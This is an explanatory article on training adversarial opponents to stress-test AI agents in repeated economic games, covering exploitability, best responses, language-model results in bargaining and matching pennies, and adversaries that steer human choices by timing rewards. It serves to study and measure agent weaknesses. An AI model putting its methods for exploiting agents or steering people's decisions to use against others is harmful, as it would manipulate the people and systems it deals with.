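# Training adversarial opponents in repeated economic games to stress-test AI agents

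## What a trained opponent measures in a repeated game

A trained adversarial opponent, or adversary, is a program that researchers optimise against one particular AI agent, the target, to find out how much a well-prepared counterparty could take from the target or how far it could steer it. The two play a game with measurable payoffs, in which they divide a sum of money, bid for an item, or decide each round whether to trust each other. Between plays, an algorithm adjusts the adversary to score better, and the test result is what the adversary earns once training ends. A supplier who has spent months studying how one buyer haggles plays a similar role, so an adversary need not be malicious.

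Economic games are well suited to stress-testing agents because the payoffs already provide a score. If an agent sells a good for less than it cost, the accounts show the loss, whereas testing a chatbot for dangerous answers requires a human or machine to judge each answer. *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026) trains its adversary only on the adversary's own profit, so nobody has to label transcripts or write a list of attacks in advance.

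### Games, policies and three kinds of repetition

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A policy, which economists call a strategy, assigns a probability to each possible next action, given anything the player could have seen so far. A language model with fixed instructions is a policy in this sense, because it takes the history of the game as text and produces a probability distribution over moves.

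In a zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors. In a general-sum game, the players' combined payoff can grow or shrink. For example, a buyer and a seller both gain if they agree on a price, and both lose if they haggle until the deal collapses. Most economic dealings are general-sum. The theory of worst-case opponents is simplest for zero-sum games, and researchers run into some trouble when they apply its terms to general-sum games.

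The word "repeated" has three meanings in this literature, and a single experiment can involve all of them.

- *Rounds.* The same players play the same small game several times, see the earlier results and add up their scores. This is what game theorists mean by a repeated game.
- *Turns.* One deal can take several moves. In the bargaining game of Wang and colleagues the players alternate, each may send a message and take an action when its turn comes, and play stops when they agree, when one walks away or when the deadline arrives.
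- *Training episodes.* An episode is one complete play, with all its rounds or turns. The adversary goes through many episodes, each from a fresh start, and improves from one to the next.

Memory differs between these cases. Within an episode the target normally sees the history and can react to it, so a target that has just suffered a betrayal in round three may well retaliate in round four. Across episodes a frozen target, whose weights and instructions stay the same throughout, keeps nothing. Every episode is its first, while the adversary arrives with all its earlier practice behind it. (Targets that go on learning while they deal with the adversary are a different problem, with methods of their own.)

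### Why freezing the target makes the problem ordinary

When two players learn at the same time, each faces an opponent whose behavior keeps changing. Holding one player's policy fixed removes this difficulty. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an early work on attacks against agents trained by reinforcement learning, starts with a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on what both players do, and fixes the victim's policy. The victim then acts according to unchanging probabilities, whether or not they are known, so the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the adversary's action. The victim has become part of the environment, and the adversary faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-player problem of reinforcement learning, defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

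The argument also applies to general-sum games and to games with more than two players. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses it for a general-sum Markov game. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which studies the seven-player board game Diplomacy without communication, holds all but one player fixed and treats the others' moves as chance events.

With the target fixed, the adversary's task fits on one line:

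φ* = argmax over φ of E[ u(φ, π) ]

π is the target's fixed policy, φ is the adversary's policy, u is the adversary's total payoff over one episode, and E averages over the randomness in the game and in both players' choices. The objective is to find the available adversary policy with the highest expected payoff against this target. Wang and colleagues write their objective in exactly this form. Other tests keep the form but change what u measures.

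The adversary can pursue this objective without access to the target's internals. As *Adversarial Policies* points out, even an attacker who knows all the rules of the game does not know the transition probabilities, because they depend on the target's policy, which the attacker cannot inspect. The adversary therefore has to learn by playing. Any procedure that uses scores to improve play will work, whether it adjusts a neural network's weights or rewrites a language model's prompt.

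*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing against itself. To estimate how vulnerable Solly was, the researchers took fixed checkpoints (copies saved at various points in its training) and trained a separate adversary against them for each position in the bidding order. In the three-player game, one adversary learned while two frozen copies of Solly filled the other seats. A compact network was enough for the adversary because its opponents did not change. The adversary's average reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints, so this method can track how much harder an agent becomes to beat as it trains.

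The target has to play in every training episode, which is a problem when the target is slow. SearchBot, the Diplomacy agent in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, runs a search before each move, so training an adversary directly against it would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead trained one against a faster network that imitated SearchBot, and argued that SearchBot was almost certainly less exploitable than the imitation. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure SearchBot's own exploitability.

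### Best response, exploitability and security value

The policy φ* in the formula is the best response to the target, the policy that earns the most against it. Training finds φ* exactly only in simple cases, so a trained adversary's earnings are generally a lower bound on the most any opponent could earn.

A player's security value is the highest payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. Each policy the player could adopt has a worst-case payoff, the lowest that any opponent could force on it, and the security value is the highest of these. In a two-player zero-sum game, by the minimax theorem, the security value equals the player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. This payoff is called the value of the game.

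Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that standard. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define the shortfall for one player as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where v* is the value of the game to that player, b(π) is the best response to its policy π, and v(π, b(π)) is what the player gets when it meets that best response. They then average δ over the two players.

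In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the value of the game is zero. Against a target that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is to always play paper. Paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, so the opponent gains 0.25 per round on average and the target's shortfall is 0.25. A target that picks each option a third of the time has a shortfall of zero because no opponent can beat it on average, but it also gains nothing on average from weak opponents, such as one that always plays rock.

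An opponent trained against a specific agent can exploit weaknesses that ordinary play between two agents misses. Timbers and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, on an agent trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method not known for producing safe play in games with hidden cards. An opponent close to equilibrium beat the agent by 0.72 per game, while a best response learned against it won 4.46 over both seats, or about 2.2 per seat. The near-equilibrium opponent was strong in general but won only about a third as much because it had not adapted to this agent's particular mistakes. The gap was much smaller in Liar's Dice, where the near-equilibrium opponent won 0.655 and the learned best response won 1.53 over both seats, or about 0.77 per seat. How much head-to-head play understates an agent's weakness evidently depends on the game.

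Exploitability also can't always separate strong players from weak ones, as Timbers and colleagues acknowledge. A strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and a program that resigns on move one are both maximally exploitable, because a perfectly prepared opponent always beats them. The first is plainly the better player, and a policy that beats it is harder to find. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose looking at how much training an adversary needs as well as its final score.

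General-sum games have no single natural value to measure exploitability against, so the tester has to choose and state a reference, such as the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Exploitability is then how much a best-responding opponent gains over that reference. This gain does not necessarily come at the target's expense.

### A ten-round prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard small example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

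If the same two players play ten rounds and both know there are ten, a self-interested player defects in round ten because no later round follows. Cooperating in round nine can't change that, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In equilibrium, both players defect in every round and earn 10 each. The security value is also 10, because a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and nobody can get more than that against an opponent who always defects.

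The next example has three frozen targets. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

The best response to either unconditional target is to defect every round, because the adversary's moves don't affect the target's later ones. Tit-for-tat requires planning. The target is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary's situation consists of the target's next move and the number of rounds left. In the last round, defection is best. With two rounds left and a target about to cooperate, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Cooperating is also better in every earlier round, because defecting gains two points immediately but loses three or four later. The best response is therefore to cooperate for nine rounds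 and defect in the tenth, which earns 27 + 5 = 32 points.

| Target | Best response | Adversary earns | Target earns | Adversary's gain over equilibrium (10) | Lowest score any opponent can force on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect in all ten rounds | 50 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate nine times, then defect | 32 | 27 | 22 | 9 |
| Always defects | Defect in all ten rounds | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

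Against tit-for-tat, the adversary scored 22 points more than it would have in equilibrium, and the target scored 27 instead of 10. Most of the adversary's gain came from cooperation that benefited both sides. Only the last round looks like exploitation, because the adversary gained two extra points there while the target lost three. That gain depends on the game having a known end. If the game were likely enough to continue after any given round, the adversary would do better to keep cooperating.

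### Profit and harm as objectives

An adversary rewarded for the target's losses would instead defect against tit-for-tat in every round. The target would lose the first round, retaliate in the other nine, and end with 9 points. The adversary would earn 14, less than half of what the profit-seeker gets, but its objective gives no weight to its own score.

The two objectives test different things. Profit-seeking shows what a self-interested counterparty would learn to do to the target, which against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. Harm-seeking shows how low the target's score can go. For tit-for-tat the minimum is 9, which is reassuring because it is only one point below the security value. A tester who had only the profit-seeking result might worry about the 32 points. The harm-seeking result alone wouldn't reveal the weak last round, because the harm-seeking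 opponent defects from the start. The two objectives are equivalent in a zero-sum game, where every point the opponent gains is a point the target loses. The choice between them also makes no difference against the two unconditional targets in the table. It matters when the target responds to how the opponent treats it, as most interesting targets do.

Rewarding the margin between the two scores works badly against tit-for-tat, because it gives the adversary no reason to prefer one of two very different policies to the other. Nine rounds of cooperation and a final defection give 32 to 27, while ten defections give 14 to 9. The margin is 5 in both cases. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own in the next round, so only the last defection can go unanswered, and the adversary can lead by no more than the gain from that one.

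The right objective for the opponent depends on whom the target will meet. A trading partner normally wants money, so profit is the natural reward for an opponent that imitates one. A competitor who would pay to drive the target out of a market is closer to an opponent rewarded for harming the target.

The bottom row of the table shows that an agent can be hard to exploit and still perform poorly. The target that always defects is unexploitable in every sense used so far, since an adversary gains nothing over equilibrium and no opponent can push the target below its security value. But it earns only 14 points against tit-for-tat, where a second tit-for-tat player would have earned 30. A test that uses only adversaries will miss this and give the target a perfect score. Anyone who changes a target to resist an adversary therefore also needs to check that it can still cooperate with opponents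 worth cooperating with.

### Tests with scripted and prompted opponents

Before anyone trained adversaries against language models in repeated games, researchers tested the models against fixed scripts or other language models given suitable instructions, and they still largely do. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, play ten-round games against one another and against simple scripts. Their prisoner's dilemma paid 8 each for mutual cooperation and 5 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 10 and the other player 0. One script always cooperated, another always defected, and a third defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. Against the third script, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and never cooperated again.

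Judged by score alone, GPT-4's permanent defection was not a weakness against this script. GPT-4 earned 90 points, with nothing in round one and 10 in each of the next nine rounds, while its opponent kept cooperating after round one and finished with 10. If GPT-4 had returned to cooperation at once, it would have earned 72 points and its opponent 82. Permanent defection scored higher because the script could not retaliate. Against an opponent that defected once and then copied GPT-4's moves, it would have earned only about 5 points a round. The test therefore showed how GPT-4 reacts to a single defection, but not how many points that reaction would lose against an opponent that takes it into account.

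In these games GPT-4 behaved like a player who cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. The best response to such a player is again to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which yields 72 + 10 = 82. None of the three scripts did this. The always-cooperating script earned 80 against GPT-4, and the other two earned 55 and 10. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and the gap between the best script and the best response is slight in this small game. A handful of scripts is much less likely to come close to the best response in a game with prices and private information to discover.

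The trust game gives an example with larger sums. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) uses a ten-round version with a language model as the sender. In each round, the model has 10 dollars and chooses how much to send. The experimenters triple what it sends, and the receiver, a program, returns a fixed 0, 50 or 100 percent of the tripled amount. A sender who knew the percentage in advance could finish with at most 100, 150 or 300 dollars respectively.

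When instructed to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini reached the full 100 dollars against the receiver that returned nothing. Against the other two receivers, o1-mini reached 0.67 and 0.33 of the maximum, and o3-mini reached 0.67 and 0.40. A sender who keeps everything gets almost exactly these fractions, 0.67 (100 out of 150) and 0.33 (100 out of 300). DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse against the receiver that returned nothing (0.93) but far better against the others (0.90 and 0.75). The o1-mini result resembles that of the always-defecting target. A sender who never sends keeps its security value of 100 dollars and cannot be exploited by any receiver, but it gives up as much as 200 dollars that it could have gained with a trustworthy partner.

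Tests against fixed-rate receivers cannot establish whether the more trusting sender is safe. Li and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as testing the receiver with amounts in the early rounds and adjusting to what comes back. This works well for telling a generous program from a stingy one when both return a fixed rate. But a receiver could exploit it by returning money for as long as this raises the next transfer, and then stopping. No fixed-rate receiver does this, so the score of 0.90 doesn't measure how DeepSeek-R1 would fare against a receiver that did.

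Any set of scripts covers only a few of the possible opponents, and its best score can never exceed that of the best response to the target. An opponent that is only prompted has the same limit. It may bargain fluently and react to what the target writes, but it hasn't been trained to exploit this particular target's weaknesses.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation by running the same attacker before and after it. In their ultimatum bargaining game, two players divide 100 points and each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates a surplus of 40 and an even division gives each side 20. Before optimisation, the attacker obtained between 20.25 and 22 points of surplus from each of the six language models under test. After optimisation against each model in turn, it obtained between 39.10 points (from GPT-5.2) and 65 (from GPT-OSS-120B). A tester who saw only the first set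 of scores would have judged all six models to be fair and equally firm bargainers.

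## Games in which the strongest opponent can be calculated

In some small games, with few actions and short histories, a tester can calculate the best response to a target instead of training an adversary to look for it. These are the only games in which a tester can check how close a trained adversary came to the most that any opponent could earn.

Matching pennies is one of the smallest such games. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the choices agree and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the target is the other player and plays heads 60 percent of the time. A matcher who always plays heads wins 60 percent of the rounds and loses 40 percent, gaining an average of 0.2 points per round. Always playing tails loses 0.2, and any mixture of the two earns an amount in between. The best response earns 0.2, and because the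 value of the game is zero, this is also the target's exploitability. The target can avoid an expected loss to an opponent who knows its strategy only by playing each side half the time, which is why equilibrium requires random play.

In practice the tester has to estimate the 60 percent from the target's choices. A tester who sees five choices and then bets on the more frequent side will pick the wrong side about 32 percent of the time, which lowers the average gain from 0.2 to about 0.07. Scoring the bet on those same five choices overstates the gain. Even against a target that flips a fair coin, betting on the more frequent side will appear to win 0.375 per round on average, although no opponent can expect to gain anything.

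### An opponent fitted to a language model's choices

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The base prize is u, and one of Row's prizes is multiplied by k, which is 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets ku, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
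| Row plays Bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects (2 − p)u from Left and (1 + p)u from Right. These are equal only when p is one half, so at any other p Column has a single best reply. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects (1 + (k − 1)q)u from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising Row's own prize therefore changes Column's equilibrium play but leaves Row's at one half.

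Most people don't play this way. Foster took the game from an experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, in which 96 percent of the human Row players chose Top when its prize was large. When told to reason step by step, the language models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at k = 8. In the sample of replies that Foster read, all 16 from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. One considered flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one". A Column player who knows that Row always plays Top can play Right every time and earn 2u instead of the equilibrium 1.5u, a third more.

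To measure such gains, Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, which differed in the letters naming the actions and in their order. The three commercial models gave 10 replies to each version and the three open-weight models gave 40. Foster randomly split the replies to each version into two halves, picked the single action that earned the most against one half, and recorded what that action earned against the other. Foster did this for models without tools and for models with a randomiser, an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1.

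| Target | Opponent's gain without randomiser (% of its equilibrium payoff) | Gain with randomiser (95% interval) | Oracle bounds with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0.0 to 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0.0 to 18.5 |
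| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 0.0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 0.0 to 15.5 |

Nemotron's 56.2 percent comes largely from its play as Column. At k = 8 Column should choose Left 12.5 percent of the time, but Nemotron without the tool chose it 46.9 percent of the time. A Row player who chooses Top against that frequency expects about 4.3u, more than twice the equilibrium payoff of 1.875u. Gemini never chose Left, so Row can earn 2u by playing Bottom, only 7 percent more than at equilibrium. Distance from equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to how much an opponent can gain from an error. Nemotron's frequency was off by 34 percentage points and Gemini's by 12.5, but Nemotron's error let Row gain almost 20 times as much.

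The Gemma 4 results show how averages can hide a weakness. With the randomiser, Gemma 4's overall choice frequencies came no closer to equilibrium, but the opponent's gain fell by more than half. The k = 2 games explain this drop. Without the randomiser, Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. This averages out to exactly 50 percent across the 12 versions of the prompt, but an opponent fitted to one version can predict every choice. With the randomiser, Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98 percent of its k = 2 decisions, and the pattern disappeared. At the higher prizes, it drew in only 7 percent and kept choosing Top. However, Foster's opponent knows which version of the prompt the target saw, including the order of the options, and a real counterparty often wouldn't.

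The opponent fitted to Claude Haiku 5.5 gained −1.5 percent. A negative gain would be impossible if the opponent knew the target's exact probabilities, because whatever the target does in this game, one of the opponent's two actions earns at least the equilibrium payoff. But the opponent is fitted to only five replies per version. Haiku used the randomiser in nearly every decision and played close to equilibrium, so the two actions earn almost the same against it. The opponent's choice between them is therefore nearly random, and whether the recorded gain is positive or negative depends on chance variation in the other five replies.

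The oracle bounds deal with this handicap. They are confidence limits on the gain of Foster's oracle, a hypothetical opponent that knows the target's exact choice probabilities for every version of the prompt. For Haiku, the bounds run from 0 to 14.3 percent, so the data are compatible both with Haiku being impossible to exploit and with it being as exploitable as Nemotron.

Foster defined this analysis after reading the replies, and so chose the measure with some knowledge of how the models behaved. This matters little for the results without the randomiser, where every confidence interval starts at 13.3 percent or higher. The smaller gains with the randomiser, such as Qwen3.8's 3.9 percent, would be more convincing if someone fixed the analysis in advance and repeated it on new replies.

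None of this was repeated play in any usual sense. Each decision began in a new conversation, the prompt described it as a one-time decision, and the target never saw what its opponent did. Foster also collected sequences of ten decisions in a separate task without an opponent or prizes, where the model had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities and could see its own earlier choices. When told to mix equally, five of the six models chose the named letter 49 to 55 percent of the time, which they achieved by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. This would be a serious weakness in repeated matching pennies. A target that switches 80 percent of the time still plays each side half the time, but an opponent who always bets on a switch gains an average of 0.6 per round.

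### Negotiators compared with equilibrium

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, presented at ICLR 2026, takes the same approach to auctions, markets and public goods games whose equilibria can be calculated. It compares the results of language-model negotiators with the equilibrium predictions, and also tests the negotiators against rational and adversarial opponents. The negotiators concede too much, give way to pressure and to anchoring (in which an extreme opening figure pulls later offers towards it), and often reach inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

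As in the prisoner's dilemma, players in a public goods game can all do better by departing from equilibrium together. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they pay into a common pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar it pays in, so in equilibrium nobody pays anything and everyone keeps 10 dollars. If all four pay in everything, each ends with 20 dollars. Similarly, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language models played ten rounds of a bidding game with prompts that suggested low bids as a signal of cooperation. They lowered their bids together, and both did better than in equilibrium.

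A concession to an adversarial opponent is different because the opponent keeps the gain. The negotiators' results against adversarial opponents are the better evidence of exploitability, although they show only how much those particular opponents took.

### Exact best responses with hidden cards

In matching pennies, the best response is one of two actions. Hidden information makes the calculation harder, because a player must act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. Kuhn poker is the standard small example, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses an enlarged version of it to test language models. In the original game, two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. The first player checks or bets a chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second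 player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets, and then the first player folds or calls. The higher card wins unless somebody folds.

A first player with the jack doesn't know whether the opponent holds the queen or the king. Game theorists call a group of situations that a player can't tell apart an information set. The first player has six of them, one for each card at the opening and one for each card after the first player checks and the opponent bets. With two actions at each, there are 2⁶ = 64 complete plans, few enough to try them all. A deck of 13 cards would give 26 information sets and about 67 million plans.

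The sequence form avoids listing the plans. A sequence is a string of one player's own choices, such as "check with the jack, then call". Each sequence gets a weight r, the probability that the player makes all the choices in it if the cards and the opponent give it the chance. As *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) sets out, the weights only have to be non-negative and add up properly from one step to the next. For the jack this means

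r(bet) + r(check) = 1

r(check, fold) + r(check, call) = r(check)

The probability of the last action in a sequence is the sequence's weight divided by the weight of the same sequence without that action. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the first player needs 13 weights, including one for the empty sequence. With 13 cards, the first player would need 53. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that, in general, the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, while the sequence form grows only polynomially.

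Once the target is frozen, the probability of any ending is the chance of the deal, times the target's probability of making its own moves, times the weight of the adversary's sequence. The first two are known, so the adversary's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the r's. Maximising this sum under equations like the two above is a linear program, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

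Take a timid target in the second seat that bets and calls only with the king. The part of the adversary's payoff that comes from holding the jack is

−(1/6) r(bet) − (1/6) r(check) − (1/6) r(check, fold) − (2/6) r(check, call)

Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. If the adversary bets with a jack, it wins one chip when the target folds a queen and loses two when the target calls with a king, which makes (1 − 2)/6 = −1/6. If it checks, it loses one chip to a queen, and against a king it loses one by folding or two by calling. Betting therefore loses 1/6 of a chip per hand on average, and checking loses at least 2/6, so the adversary should bet every jack. By the same calculation, it should check a queen and fold to a bet, which breaks even, and it wins 2/6 with a king. In total it earns 1/6 of a chip per hand, the most any adversary could earn against this target when playing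 first, however long it trained. In equilibrium the first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the target's exploitability in this seat is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand.

Calculating the strongest opponent requires the target's action probabilities at every information set. The tester can read these directly from a poker program, but normally has to estimate a language model's by sampling its replies. *StratFormer* (2026) uses Leduc hold'em, a six-card game, because exact best responses can be computed there. The game has 936 information sets, so forty samples at each would require more than 37,000 replies. Errors in the estimates carry over to the calculated best response, and *StratFormer* warns that a best response built on a wrong model of the player it faces can be highly exploitable.

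### Targets that react to history

The number of possible histories grows very quickly when a game is repeated. Rock-paper-scissors has nine outcomes per round, so ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses games of 1,000 rounds. The players are 43 programs, or bots, from two tournaments held in the early 2000s, and many of the bots choose each move by analysing all the previous rounds.

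One of the simplest, Copybot, plays whatever beats its opponent's last move. After rock it plays paper, so the opponent should play scissors. Copybot then plays rock, so the opponent should play paper, and so on. An opponent that follows this rule wins every round after the first. Copybot then plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, so its overall frequencies look like equilibrium play. Foster's method of picking a single best action would fail badly, because Copybot beats any repeated action from the second round on. The adversary has to plan ahead, as it does against tit-for-tat.

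Lanctot and colleagues could not calculate exact best responses to such players, so they estimated exploitability in two ways. First, they played each bot against all 43 and took the score of its most successful opponent, which averaged 316.1 points out of a possible 1,000. Second, they trained eight adversaries against each bot, using two learning algorithms with memories of one, three, five or ten rounds, and took the best score, which averaged 420.3. On average, the best ready-made opponent therefore scored about three quarters as much as the best trained one, even though many of the 43 bots were written by people trying to win a tournament.

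Both figures are still lower bounds, and such bounds can be far below the true exploitability. In the same benchmark, the researchers tested an agent that used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict the opponent's next move from the history, and always played the move that beats the prediction. The most successful of the 43 bots took only 45.8 points from this agent. But the agent used no randomness, so an adversary with a copy of the model could work out each of its moves in advance and win all 1,000 rounds. The true exploitability is therefore about 22 times the estimate.

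Estimates can also be too high. An agent that plays at random cannot lose on average to anyone, yet Lanctot and colleagues measured an exploitability of 9.31 for it. They suggest that this was partly because they took the maximum of many noisy averages, so the luckiest of 43 opponents appeared to win. Replaying the top-scoring bot in fresh games would remove this error, as scoring on the second half of the replies does in Foster's study.

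### Why the calculation fails for free text

When agents bargain in ordinary language, every possible message is an action. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10⁶⁰ forms, and a negotiation has several messages. The sequence form is small relative to the game tree, but with a tree this large it is still too big to solve. A tester also could not estimate the target's probabilities at each point, because almost no conversation would occur twice. Most messages surely have the same effect as thousands of others, but nobody knows in advance which ones do, and a stress test is meant to find the odd phrase that makes a model drop its price.

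Researchers can calculate an equilibrium for a simplified game in which only prices count. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) does this for bargaining between buyers and suppliers. Its formal model predicts agreement within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both sides. The paper compares language models with this prediction to measure how often they miss such deals, how long they take to agree, and how much of the available surplus they lose. The equilibrium is a reference point, but it doesn't measure how much a persuasive opponent could gain from a particular model.

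The rules of the ultimatum game used by Wang and colleagues limit any attacker's surplus to 70 points, the full 100 minus its own cost. Their optimised attacker came close to that limit against GPT-OSS-120B, with 65 points, but stayed well below it against GPT-5.2, with 39.10.

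## An adversary trained on a model of human players

Training an adversary directly against people is difficult because it needs many thousands of practice games, and a person takes minutes over each one and expects payment. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead fitted a neural network to human play, trained an adversary against the network, and then had the adversary play real people. The Diplomacy researchers used a similar stand-in for SearchBot, but they measured only the stand-in's exploitability. Dezfouli and colleagues also tested their adversaries on the real targets, so their results show how much of an adversary's success carries over from the model to the people it imitates.

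### From recorded play to a trained adversary

The researchers start by collecting ordinary play. People play the game without an adversary, and the researchers record every choice and every reward.

They then fit a recurrent neural network, the learner model, to these records. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, called its internal state, which is a short list of numbers. At each step this one reads the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever is now on the screen. It updates its internal state and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Training adjusts the network's weights Θ to minimise

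L(Θ) = −Σ log π(a)

where a is the action a person actually took, π(a) is the probability that the network gave it beforehand, and the sum runs over all people and all trials. The loss is low when the network gave high probabilities to what people went on to do. The networks were tiny. Dezfouli and colleagues used between 3 and 10 recurrent cells, depending on the task.

Next they freeze the learner model's weights. Its internal state still changes, so it continues to imitate how a person's preferences shift over a session. In this respect it resembles a language model with fixed weights that reads a growing history.

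The adversary then trains against the frozen learner model by reinforcement learning. The model's future choices depend on the past only through its internal state, so the adversary can use that state as its own description of the situation. For two of the three tasks, the researchers used deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the total future reward from each available move. For the third, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), the method that also produced the Leduc poker agent. A2C makes a move more likely if it turns out better than a second network predicted.

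Finally, the adversary plays against people. The learner model now takes the person's choices as input instead of making its own, and updates its internal state after each one. The adversary uses that state to choose its next action.

The researchers needed a model of human players because of the scale of the training. For the first task, they compared 18 training set-ups at nine stages each and scored every version in 2,000 simulated sessions, for a total of 324,000 sessions. At the 40 cents they paid each participant, that comparison alone would have cost about $130,000 with real people. The procedure does not require a human target, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

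### Closed-loop and open-loop adversaries

The adversary just described is closed-loop, meaning that it reacts to the individual. An open-loop adversary receives neither the person's choices nor the learner model's internal state. During training it still gets a score for how the learner model responded, so it learns which sequences of events work well on average, then uses the same policy on everyone.

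A closed-loop adversary can imitate any open-loop one by ignoring the player's actions, so with an accurate model and enough training it should do at least as well. But it needs a live connection to the player, and it relies on the learner model to track each player's behavior accurately.

In two of the experiments, the adversary controls the rewards or the pictures on the screen, whereas an ordinary opponent only makes its own moves. Without a limit, this control would make the task trivial. An adversary trained to make people choose the left button could reward them every time they press it and never reward the right one, which would show only that people like rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore fixed how many rewards or pictures of each kind these adversaries must use, and let them choose only the timing.

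### Steering people between two options

The first experiment is a bandit task. In each of 100 trials, a person picks the left or the right square on a screen and sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay, but the person learns the result only for the square they picked. The researchers name one side in advance as the wanted option, and the adversary earns a reward whenever the person chooses it.

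The adversary must place exactly 25 rewards on each side. Once a side has 25, it gets no more, and if the adversary has placed too few, the program puts the missing rewards on the last trials. Because both sides have the same number of rewards, a player has no reason to prefer either one at the outset.

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated players that used Q-learning, a simple rule in which a player keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and more often picks the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a learner model to 1,000 of these players without using any knowledge of the rule. For the human version, they fitted a learner model to earlier data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

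| Adversary trained on | Tested against | Choices of the wanted option |
|---|---|---|
| Model of Q-learners | Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | The same model | 73.8% |
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |
| Model of people | The same model | 76.4% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

The last two rows show each adversary playing against the other's target. Each lost most of its effect, so the adversaries had learned some tactics specific to their targets and some that work more generally.

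The adversary's main strategy is to waste the 25 rewards it must place on the unwanted option. A reward can attract people to that option only if they find it, so the adversary places it on a trial when the person will probably choose the other one. If the person picks the wanted option with 90 percent probability on each of those trials, they will find only two or three of the 25 rewards on average, compared with 12 or 13 if they were equally likely to choose either option.

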